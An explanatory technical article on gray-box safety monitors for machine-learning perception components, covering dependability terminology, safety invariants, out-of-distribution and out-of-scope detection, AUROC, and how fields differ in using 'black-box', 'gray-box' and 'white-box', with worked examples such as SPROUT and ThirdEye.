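# Gray-box safety monitoring of machine-learning components

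## What is a safety monitor, and why does a machine-learning component need one?

A safety monitor is a component that watches another component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when it detects signs of a failure. Engineers have built safety monitors since at least the early 1990s, under names like safety bag, safety kernel and guardian agent. Most were for machines whose dangerous states engineers could list in advance, such as a robot driving too fast with its arm extended or a vehicle coming too close to a wall. Machine learning makes monitoring harder. A car that finds pedestrians in camera images relies on a trained model, a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, and nobody can list in advance the images it will get wrong. Gray-box monitors, which may read a model's inputs, internal states and outputs but may not modify the model, are one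 response to this problem.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably rely on a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the field's terms and distinguishes three that everyday speech runs together. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error. For example, a robot's speed controller might contain a wrong constant (the fault). If the program uses that constant only on slopes, the fault can lie dormant for years. When the robot reaches a ramp, the program computes a wrong speed (the error), and the wrong speed reaches the motors (the failure of the controller). For the robot as a whole, the controller's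 failure is a fault, which may not cause the robot itself to fail.

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present. Designers need it because they never prevent or find every fault before a system goes into use. It has two steps, detecting the error and recovering from it. A safety monitor is a separate component that does both, and engineers usually keep it simple so that it has fewer faults itself. Its detection can still produce a false alarm, when it signals a failure that has not happened, or a miss, when it does not signal one that has.

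### How engineers derive a classical monitor

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that shares an industrial site with people. The engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they ask what would happen if each step of the robot's planned operation came late, didn't happen, or was replaced by something else. This takes a lot of work. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes the analysis for a robot that measures the brightness of airport runway lamps at night, which covered 1,623 possible deviations and identified ten serious hazards. Only four of those were suitable for a monitor. Most of the others were handled through operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will visit.

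For the robot among people, one result of the analysis is an objective in plain language: the platform must not collide with a human. A monitor cannot evaluate that sentence, so the engineers translate it into quantities that sensors deliver. A laser measures the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle. The robot's speed *v* and the deceleration *a* of its brakes give the braking distance, and the condition that must always hold, the safety invariant, is

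*d* > *v*² / (2*a*).

Suppose the robot drives at 1.4 meters per second and its brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second. It then needs 0.98 meters to stop. The monitor and the brakes also need time to react, and if that takes 0.3 seconds, the robot covers another 0.42 meters. A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 0.98 meters away therefore intervenes too late, so engineers add a margin. Masson divides the possible states into safe, warning and catastrophic ones, with the margin as the warning zone. The monitor intervenes as soon as the robot enters this zone, which here begins 1.4 meters from the obstacle. A worst-case analysis of the machine's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time determines the width of the zone.

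Enforcing a safety rule can stop a robot from doing its job, even when the rule is clear. Masson used *SMOF*, a framework that automatically generates monitoring rules from the results of a hazard analysis. By default, it looks for rules that keep the robot out of every catastrophic state and still let it reach all the others. When a full stop was the only available reaction, SMOF found no such rules for keeping the runway robot out of a forbidden zone, because the robot would halt safely at the edge of the zone and then stay there.

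### Why nobody can write that rule for a pedestrian in an image

Every term in the braking rule is a physical quantity that an instrument measures. It is harder to write a rule for an emergency braking system that must stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser measures distances but cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be nearly unusable. The camera image does contain the information, but as a huge grid of color values, and nobody knows an inequality over those values that holds exactly when a pedestrian is present. If someone did, the car could use it instead of the model. Developers use machine learning because they don't have this specification, so the monitor doesn't have it either.

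The remaining signals come from the model itself, which in this field is nearly always a neural network. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. During training, a procedure adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs fit a large set of labeled examples. The weights then stay fixed. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference, and this is when safety monitors operate.

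The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "car" and "cyclist" into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These values always add up to one, so the first should not be read as a 94% chance that there is a pedestrian. If the network is shown a dog, for which it has no class, it will still divide the whole sum among the three classes and may give nearly all of it to one of them. A monitor that rejects answers only when their top value is low can miss such errors. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax is only a normalization and often yields overconfident predictions.

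It is hard for an engineer to write a meaningful rule about activations deeper in the network. Everyone knows what "too high" means for the robot's speed and why it matters, but if unit 212 of the fifth layer has the value 3.7, nobody knows whether that is too high. This is because training adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes on the examples, without requiring any single unit to stand for something in particular. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call rules on neuron values opaque and uninformative from the standpoint of system safety. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, describe the same problem in software testing, where neurons lack the clear meaning that variables have in an ordinary program.

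Monitors for machine learning therefore learn from data. Their designers record the model's signals on many examples and look for patterns that go with correct or incorrect answers. These monitors lack the braking rule's guarantee, which follows from physics as long as the laser and the brakes behave as assumed. They are statistical, like the models they check, and can be wrong about inputs that the model gets right.

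### What happens after an alarm

Fault tolerance requires detecting a fault and responding to it, but research has mostly focused on detection. Ferreira and colleagues find that in most studies of machine-learning monitors, the alarm is a simple flag, and the researchers do not investigate what the system should do next.

The mildest reaction is to reject the output, so the rest of the system gets no answer for that input. A wrong answer from the model is a fault for the component that receives it and can cause that component to fail. If the answer is plausible, the component can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. An aircraft that receives a runway position 50 meters off may steer by it. If it receives no position, it can rely on another instrument for the moment or alert the crew. Dependability engineers call a system fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by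 delivering nothing, and a monitor that rejects outputs moves the model toward that behavior. Rejection helps only if the wider system can manage without the answer, at least for a while.

Often the system cannot manage for long without the component's output, and something else has to take over. One design switches to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust more. This is hard to do for vision, because the backup also needs to know where the pedestrians are and usually can find out only from another learned model. Designers then fall back on emergency braking or a human driver. Neither is safe everywhere, because a human may take over too late when only seconds are available, and a car that stops on a highway creates a new hazard. Switching a machine off can also do harm. Masson cites a robot that has pinned a person against an object, where a shutdown leaves the person stuck.

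### Operational domain, training distribution and model scope

The designers of a safety monitor must decide what should trigger an alarm. Three boundaries are in use, which Dario and colleagues illustrate with a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the specified conditions under which the system is meant to work. For the landing model, it includes a cone of aircraft positions in front of the runway, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away and at most 4 degrees to either side. An image taken 6 degrees to the side is outside the ODD, even if the image is good. Checking the aircraft's position takes only a position sensor and a few inequalities, so an ODD monitor can be a classical monitor.

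An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one not drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For example, if a defective camera covers the image with random noise, the image is unlike anything in the model's training data, even if the aircraft is where it should be.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one on which a particular model gives a wrong answer. For example, the model might miss the runway in a clear daylight image taken from inside the cone, where a different model might find it. During flight, nobody can tell for certain which images are out of scope without knowing the correct answer, so a monitor can only estimate this.

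People often treat the first two boundaries as stand-ins for the third, on the reasonable assumption that models do worse on unfamiliar ground. They do, somewhat. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to their test images, the model's error rate rose from 20% to 29%. But that leaves 71% of the foggy images on which the model was still right, and there the image is out of distribution and within the model's scope. (The written ODD excludes fog as well. The dataset held no weather information, however, so the ODD monitor in the experiment checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.)

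The cone is an even weaker guide to the model's errors. The published figures imply that the model erred on about 20% of the ordinary test images inside the cone and about 22% of those outside it, although it had trained only on images from inside. An image counted as wrong if even one box was missing or badly placed. A monitor that enforced the cone perfectly would still have missed most of the errors.

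Many researchers use the term "OOD detector" loosely, for any method that flags unusual activations. Dario and colleagues reserve it for monitors that look only at the input data, because an unusual activation may come from a strange image or from the model processing a normal one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Under their scheme, monitors that read activations are OMS monitors and should fairly be judged by whether they catch wrong answers.

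### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

Most learned monitors give each input a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and reject the input if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a monitor gives scores of 9, 7 and 4 to three images that the model got wrong, and 5, 3, 2 and 1 to four that it got right. A threshold of 6 misses one wrong answer and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 3.5 catches all three wrong answers but raises one false alarm. Lowering it to zero rejects everything. Bensalem and colleagues remark that a network whose monitor lets nothing pass is safe but performs badly.

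Researchers can compare monitors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases rejected as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. The example has twelve pairs of one bad and one good image, and the bad image has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

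An AUROC means little without knowing which cases counted as bad. Rejecting a foggy image that the model read correctly is a success if the bad cases are the OOD inputs, but a false alarm if they are the model's errors. Ferreira and colleagues note that switching between these definitions requires only relabeling the existing test images, and they favor labeling by the model's errors.

The AUROC also does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of 10,000 inputs, and its monitor catches all 100 errors but also rejects 5% of the correct answers. That 5% is 495 inputs, so about five in six alarms are false. The measures called safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost make this visible because they count outcomes as shares of all inputs.

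## What does "gray-box" mean, and who uses the word differently?

In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues used a monitor that reads the logits behind each detection. They link it to gray-box monitoring, which they define as monitoring that may read any input, state or output of the model but may not change the model, even by retraining it. Most of the confusion about the word arises because other fields specify only what a monitor may read or only what it may change, or treat the two as linked.

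### The same idea without the word

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that operate outside a network, do not modify it, and can observe its inputs, internal representations or outputs. The survey focuses on these monitors because they preserve the network's certification, need no retraining and can plug into an existing system. Certification relies on test results, which no longer describe the network once its weights change.

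Schotschneider and colleagues also write that their monitors do not require data from training time. Taken literally, this condition would exclude many of the monitors they survey, such as those that store the range of activations seen on the training data. The definition by Dario and colleagues has no such condition.

Ferreira and colleagues make nearly the same distinction with the terms "internal" and "external". An internal mechanism is part of the model, which developers train to return both an answer and some indication of how far to trust it. An external mechanism is an independent component that a separate team can build later. The terms refer to whether the monitor is part of the model, so a separate monitor that reads the network's hidden layers still counts as external.

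The internal group includes Bayesian networks, which give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value, and classifiers that learn to abstain. It also includes networks with built-in knowledge of their subject, such as an object detector made of a hierarchy of classifiers. If one level detects a dog and another detects no animal, at least one of them is wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues sort external mechanisms by their source of data, which can be the model's inputs, its hidden layers, its outputs or other sensors. For example, a monitor can use a laser scanner to check whether the shapes in a road scene fit the labels the network gave each pixel. The model never received the scanner's data, so "external" is slightly broader here than in a definition limited to the model's own inputs, states and outputs.

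Training the monitor and the model together, as a single network, can improve performance on a specific task. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless have doubts about classifiers that learn to abstain, because any change to the built-in monitor means retraining the whole model. This fits badly with the common practice of starting from an open-source network. They also argue that separate teams bring different expertise, which makes the monitor less likely to share the model's biases.

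### Gray as partial knowledge

The word is also common in software testing. A black-box tester tries inputs and looks at the outputs without knowing how the program works, while a white-box tester has broad access to its internal structure. A gray-box tester has partial knowledge, for example from seeing the design documents but not the source code. These terms describe how much the tester knows about the program, not whether the tester may change it.

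Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks running programs against formal specifications, uses the word for a different kind of partial knowledge. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, study rules that concern several runs of a program at once. Suppose a privacy rule requires every run to have the same timing as some different run, so that an outsider who sees only the timing can't tell which of the two took place. A monitor observes a run whose timing matches none of the earlier ones. It can't report a violation, because a matching run may come later, and it can't report that the rule holds, because some later run may have no match. Stucki and colleagues prove that for a large class of such rules, no monitor that only watches the runs can reach a verdict.

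Their solution is to give the monitor a description of the runs the program can produce. If this description rules out any other run with the same timing, the monitor can report a violation at once. Let *O* be what the monitor has observed so far and *S* the set of behaviors the program can produce. The rule is definitely violated if every behavior in *S* that continues *O* breaks it, and definitely satisfied if every such behavior obeys it. Otherwise, the monitor returns a question mark. A black-box monitor must treat every conceivable behavior as possible, a gray-box monitor works with an approximation of *S*, and a white-box monitor knows *S* exactly.

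Activation monitors have almost the opposite kind of access. They read the network's internals while it runs, but nobody can give them a useful description of everything the network might do. Their verdicts are also weaker, because a monitor that learned from examples can be wrong, whereas a sound monitor in the sense of Stucki and colleagues never has to take back a verdict. Some neural-network monitors do have a third verdict. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses "uncertainty" for activations that lie where the regions recorded for correct and incorrect answers overlap.

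The last of these older scales comes from AI auditing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, grade the access that auditors have to an AI system:

- With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as activations or the probabilities from which a language model samples its words.
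- White-box access is full access. It includes weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect another. Auditors may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development and use, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They add a very light shade of grey called de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

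This scale suits auditors, who may want to fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a dormant harmful capability. It is awkward for safety monitors because it increases permission to read and permission to change together. A monitor that may read every weight and activation but change nothing falls between limited and full access. The scale is hard to apply even to activations alone. Casper and colleagues list activations as an example of grey-box information, but their overview of auditing techniques marks methods that need weights or activations as impossible with grey-box access. The overview uses one of many possible levels of grey-box access, sampling probabilities, as its example.

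### Why activation monitors are often "white-box"

In research on language models, a monitor that reads activations is usually called "white-box". Much of this work is on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and groups them by their access to the model. Black-box detectors read only the generated text, for example by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. Gray-box detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the words or word pieces it produces one at a time. White-box detectors, which include probes, read hidden states or attention maps.

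*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses the same division for models that answer questions about medical images. *Mycelium* (2026) instead counts both uncertainty signals and hidden states as white-box. *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024) counts output distributions and hidden states as gray-box and has no white-box category for these detectors, so it would classify a hidden-state probe as gray-box where *Mycelium* would classify it as white-box.

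The three-way division mostly follows what companies make available. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) explains that commercial interfaces commonly return token probabilities, while reading activations typically requires running the model on one's own machines. This is a sensible way to sort detectors when choosing one, but it doesn't indicate whether a detector modifies the model.

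The difference in usage also makes results easy to misread across fields. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses the ten most probable tokens at each step and their probabilities. It can distinguish a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" from one that splits it between "big" and "huge". On GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, the detector achieved a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a detector that uses only the probabilities. A reader who knows the word from safety monitoring might take this as evidence for reading activations, but the detector does not read them.

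Researchers who check whether someone has tampered with a network use the words in yet another way. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) call a method white-box if it has full access to the network's weights and architecture, and grey-box if it can read the numbers that enter the last layer. Their own method measures the electrical power a chip draws while running the network, and they call it black-box because the model's owner doesn't have to disclose anything. But the power depends on the calculations inside the network, so the measurements still reveal something about its internals.

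### Separating reading from changing

A checklist from image recognition already keeps the two questions apart. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, wanted a test that warns users when an image classifier receives different kinds of images from those it was trained for. One network in their study recognized a skiing picture correctly but labeled it "shovel" when they turned it upside down, and it labeled a completely black image "web site". Since most users rely on networks that someone else has trained, a test that needs a special training procedure is of little use to them. Sun and Lampert therefore set four conditions:

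- **Universal:** the same procedure works for different network architectures.
- **Pretrained-ready:** it works with a finished network and requires no special steps during training.
- **Black-box-ready:** it requires no knowledge of the network's internals, such as its depth, activation functions or weights.
- **Nonparametric:** it requires no advance knowledge of how the data might change.

Their own test meets all four. It collects the highest softmax value for each image in a batch and compares these values with a reference set, recorded while an expert ensured conditions were normal. For every confidence level, the test compares the share of values below that level in the batch and in the reference set. It raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds roughly √(−0.5 ln(α/2) / *m*), where *m* is the number of images in the batch and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. For 100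 images and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.16. The result applies to the whole batch, and the test can only suggest which images caused the alarm.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) apply the four conditions to their own monitor. It records the range of values that each unit in a watched layer takes on training examples and rejects inputs that produce values outside those ranges. (The box in the title is a set of these ranges, not a black or white box.) They describe the monitor as universal, pretrained-ready and nonparametric, but not black-box-ready, because it reads hidden layers. They contrast it with an earlier monitor that works only for networks whose units replace negative values with zero.

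In these terms, a gray-box monitor must be pretrained-ready but doesn't have to be black-box-ready. The table sorts some common methods by what they read and what they change.

| Method | What it reads | What it changes in the monitored model | Gray-box monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The model's output values | Nothing | Yes, but black-box access is enough |
| Box monitor | Activations | Nothing | Yes |
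| Probe | Activations | Nothing | Yes |
| Ensemble | Outputs of the model and of additional models | Nothing, if the original model still gives the answer | Yes, but black-box access is enough |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Outputs of repeated runs | Switches off random units during these runs | Only if the runs leave the original answer alone |
| Classifier trained to abstain | Its own internal signals | Architecture and training | No |

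Box monitors and probes are the clearest cases of gray-box monitoring. Building either one takes example data, and a probe is itself a trained classifier, but neither changes the monitored model's weights. A softmax monitor also fits the definition by Dario and colleagues, which allows a monitor to read everything but doesn't require it to. But the label "black-box" is more useful to an engineer, because a softmax monitor works without access to the hidden layers. This assumes that the model outputs its softmax values along with its answer. If it outputs only the word "pedestrian", a monitor needs deeper access to see how confident the model was.

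An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. If four of five networks report a pedestrian and the fifth reports a cyclist, the disagreement is a warning sign. Ferreira and colleagues count ensembles among the methods that monitor outputs. That classification makes sense when one network gives the answer and the others only check it. When the system acts on the majority vote, the ensemble has replaced the original model, and engineers need to assess the safety of the whole group.

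Classifiers that learn to abstain are not gray-box, because the ability is trained into the network. Ferreira and colleagues cite SelectiveNet, which learns to classify and to reject inputs at the same time. It might abstain very well, but an engineer who already has a certified network would have to replace that network to use SelectiveNet. An engineer can also make a finished classifier abstain by setting a threshold on its softmax confidence, which doesn't change the model, so knowing that a method abstains isn't enough to tell whether it is gray-box.

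### Borderline cases

In harder cases, a useful test is whether disconnecting the monitor would change the model's answer to any input. If it would not, the monitor has not modified the model. A working monitor does stop some answers from reaching the rest of the system, but only after the model has produced them.

The surveys disagree, for example, about Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units for each example so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input many times and look at how much the outputs vary. The answer is stable if the softmax value for "pedestrian" stays between 0.90 and 0.95 in every run, and suspicious if the value jumps between 0.3 and 0.9.

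Ferreira and colleagues call Monte Carlo dropout an internal mechanism. Schotschneider and colleagues list it under output monitoring, even though they exclude methods that modify the network. Henzinger and colleagues point out that it requires access to the network's structure to add the dropout functions. Each view has some merit because the classification depends on the implementation. If a copy of the network performs the random runs and the original still gives the answer, disconnecting the monitor doesn't affect the model. But if the system uses the average of the random runs as its answer, those runs are part of the model.

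The same reasoning applies to methods that clip activations, such as ReAct, which limits unusually large activations near the end of the network before calculating a confidence score. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units with activations of 2 and 9. The logit for "car" is twice the first activation, and the logit for "pedestrian" equals the second, so the model answers "pedestrian", by 9 to 4. Clipping activations at 3 reduces the second to 3 and leaves the first unchanged, so "car" now wins by 4 to 3. If only the monitor's score uses the clipped values, the model is unmodified and still answers "pedestrian". If engineers build the clipping into the model, it answers "car", and they have a different model to test.

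Definitions of gray-box may differ on whether it includes scores that need gradients. An ordinary run of the network produces activations but no gradients. Calculating gradients takes an additional backward pass, for which the monitor needs the network's weights and the structure of its calculation. Whether this counts as gray-box under the definition by Dario and colleagues depends on what "state" includes. If it includes the weights, the monitor can calculate the gradients on its own copy of the network without interfering with the original. Casper and colleagues place gradient-based methods beyond grey-box access. Their stricter classification is useful to engineers as a warning that a system may expose its activations without providing gradients.

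ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, uses gradients to find a small change to the image that would make the model more confident, then runs the model on the altered image. It also rescales the logits before calculating the softmax. Confidence usually rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. The model's weights and its original answer stay the same, so ODIN passes the disconnection test. But it has to feed the model an input of its own, which permission to read does not automatically include. Sun and Lampert mention smart cameras as devices where users may be unable to influence the input. On such a device, a monitor could run ODIN only on a separate copy of the network.

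## Why look inside the model instead of only at its inputs and outputs?

Engineers often have no access to a model's activations, and getting access can be costly. Many monitors use only the input, the output or both. Some work well, so looking inside the model needs a justification.

### Monitors that read the input

The simplest monitors check whether an image resembles the training images in a few basic respects. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy of every training image. (Entropy is low if a few pixel values make up most of the image and high if the values are spread out.) They fitted a probability distribution to each property and used it to set limits that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. An overexposed image will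 probably fail the brightness check. But an image of a truck parked on the runway may pass all four checks, because the properties describe the image's overall appearance and not its content.

Reconstruction monitors take in more of the image. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on ordinary images until the rebuilt ones are close to the originals. The monitor's score is the mean squared difference between the two,

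(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²,

where *x*ᵢ is a value in the original image, *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt value and *n* is the number of values. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads usually rebuilds a snowy road badly, so the snowy image gets a high score. SelfOracle, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested on three self-driving models, works this way. Its best version compresses each camera image into only two numbers. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that people call such monitors black-box even though they need the monitored model's training data. They consider "data-box" more accurate.

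Other monitors estimate how probable an input is under the distribution of the training data and reject improbable ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better estimate can make a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centered on 0, unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centered on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector that uses this model has an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92, but the designer would have to know in advance that unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger.

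None of these scores depends on the monitored model, so they don't indicate which unusual images it can handle. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) address this by measuring the model's accuracy on deliberately degraded images. Their model recognizes seven speed limits on German road signs and is right on 98% of clear images. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur, counting none as a level, to make 25 versions of a dataset of 4,110 images. The model's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 versions, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three. They labeled every image with the accuracy range of its version and trained a second network to predict this label from the image alone. In a car, the three labels would mean driving normally, limiting the speed, and stopping or handing over to a human.

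The monitor predicted the right label for 92% of the test images, whereas always predicting "normal" would have been right for 60%. However, the test was fairly easy because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training data contained other versions of the test photographs. All the images in a version also have the same label, so the monitor learns how bad the conditions are on average. If the model misreads a clear image of a 30 sign as an 80, the label is still "normal".

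### Monitors that read the output

Output monitors for classifiers usually start with the maximum softmax probability. Its overconfidence is easy to reproduce. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, it returned a digit with a softmax probability between 0.95 and 1.

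One remedy is to divide all the logits by a constant greater than 1, the temperature, before calculating the softmax. In the earlier pedestrian example, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 3 lowers the top value from 0.936 to 0.61. With this temperature and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could reject many of the clothes while still accepting the digits about as well as before. ODIN combines this rescaling with its small change to the image. An adversarial attack does the reverse of that change, following the gradient to make the network less confident in its answer.

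The softmax also discards information that the logits contain. Suppose one image produces logits of 2 and 0, and another produces 12 and 10. The top softmax value is about 0.88 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score preserves their overall level:

*E* = −log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ).

The energy is about −2.1 for the first image and −12.1 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energies, so the monitor rejects an input if its energy is too high. A threshold of −5 would reject the first image and accept the second. The monitor needs the logits themselves because the softmax values don't determine their overall level.

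Monitors that use these scores still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with several output scores, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the monitors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. One reason is that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its own classes fits best. A familiar photo that shows two objects may leave it uncertain, while a strange object may resemble exactly one class. A monitor meant to catch wrong answers can reasonably reject the photo with two objects, but no monitor should accept the strange object.

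For video, Cheng and colleagues describe monitors that compare successive frames and raise an alarm when an object changes class or disappears. If a pedestrian becomes a bicycle for one frame and then a pedestrian again, at least one classification was wrong. Another monitor uses the training data to check whether an object's size is plausible for its place in the image. Comparing frames delays the alarm. At 10 frames per second, waiting for three more frames takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 meters per second travels 6 meters. Comparing frames also can't catch an error that stays the same, such as a pedestrian the model misses in every frame.

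### SPROUT: combining signals from outside

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these signals in a wrapper called SPROUT. SPROUT has nine kinds of uncertainty measures and uses those that suit the task. Some, such as the reconstruction error and the share of values outside their usual range, describe the input, while others, such as the highest probability, describe the output. SPROUT can also train additional classifiers for the same task and measure how well they agree with the monitored one, or check whether the monitored classifier gives similar inputs the same answer. An adjudicator, itself a trained classifier, uses all these measures to accept or reject the answer.

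Since the adjudicator uses only the uncertainty measures, engineers can reuse it on new tasks. Khokhar and colleagues tested this on 35 datasets, four of images and 31 of tabular data from sources such as network traffic, biometric sensors and hard drives. For classifiers trained on labelled tabular data, they trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million predictions from 26 datasets and tested it on the other five, then repeated this with different splits. For images, they trained it on three datasets and tested it on the fourth.

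SPROUT's benefit varied greatly between tasks. On one network-intrusion dataset, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the inputs, including all the errors, so it rejected almost no correct answers. On photographs of food, it reduced the share of undetected errors by the image network AlexNet from 16.7% to 3.3%. The improvement was small on pictures of flowers and facial expressions. SPROUT at least halved the undetected errors of classifiers trained without labels, but many errors remained undetected on data from a power plant's control system. Classification took four to five times as long with SPROUT.

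Much of SPROUT's strength seems to come from the additional classifiers. In the image version, agreement with five other networks had an importance of 0.48 in the adjudicator's decisions, compared with 0.18 for the maximum softmax probability (the importances of all measures add up to 1). The additional classifiers may also explain the result for logistic regression, because they included XGBoost, which usually does very well on tabular data. An engineer whose checker is much better than the monitored model should consider using the checker instead.

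### Faults that leave the input unchanged

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) argues that a monitor outside the model cannot detect faults in the model itself. For example, a steering network trained on mislabeled images might drive the car off the road in good weather. The camera images resemble the training images until the car leaves its lane, so a reconstruction monitor has nothing unusual to detect. A separate monitor may also generalize differently from the model. An autoencoder might raise a false alarm because it reconstructs light snow badly, even though the steering network copes with it. It might also miss a failure because it accurately reconstructs an image that the network misreads.

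The argument for looking inside the model is weaker when the alternative is monitoring its outputs, since a fault in the model can show up there. But the steering network in this study returns a single angle, so there are no softmax values to check.

ThirdEye, a monitor built by Stocco and colleagues, uses attention maps, which indicate how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. For an image *x* and a network *f*, the map is the gradient ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*. ThirdEye averages the maps of 20 slightly noisy copies of the image to stabilize the result. The map highlights the edges of the lane in normal driving, but may also highlight much of the background before a failure. ThirdEye reduces the maps to a score, such as the average change from one frame to the next, and raises an alarm if the highest score within a second exceeds a limit derived from normal driving. It is a borderline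 case of gray-box monitoring because it leaves the network unchanged but needs its gradients.

Stocco and colleagues compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle on 349 failures in a driving simulator. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and the rest happened in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of the network driving. The table shows the results for the version of ThirdEye that measures the change between frames, averaged over predictions one, two and three seconds before the failure. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

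| Cause of failure | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Damaged networks | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

These results fit the argument, since ThirdEye had its largest advantage on the damaged networks, while SelfOracle predicted slightly more of the failures in milder weather. ThirdEye predicted all of the damaged networks' failures both one and three seconds ahead. SelfOracle predicted 97% of them one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead, probably because the camera image becomes unusual only when the car is already leaving the road.

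The paper's headline figures exaggerate the difference between ThirdEye and SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye's score, which combines precision and recall, is 142% higher than SelfOracle's in severe weather. But they give SelfOracle's score as 33%, while their own formula gives about 68% from its precision and recall. The improvement would then be closer to 20%. On average, more than half of the alarms from each monitor were false, and the experiment covered only one type of steering network in one simulator.

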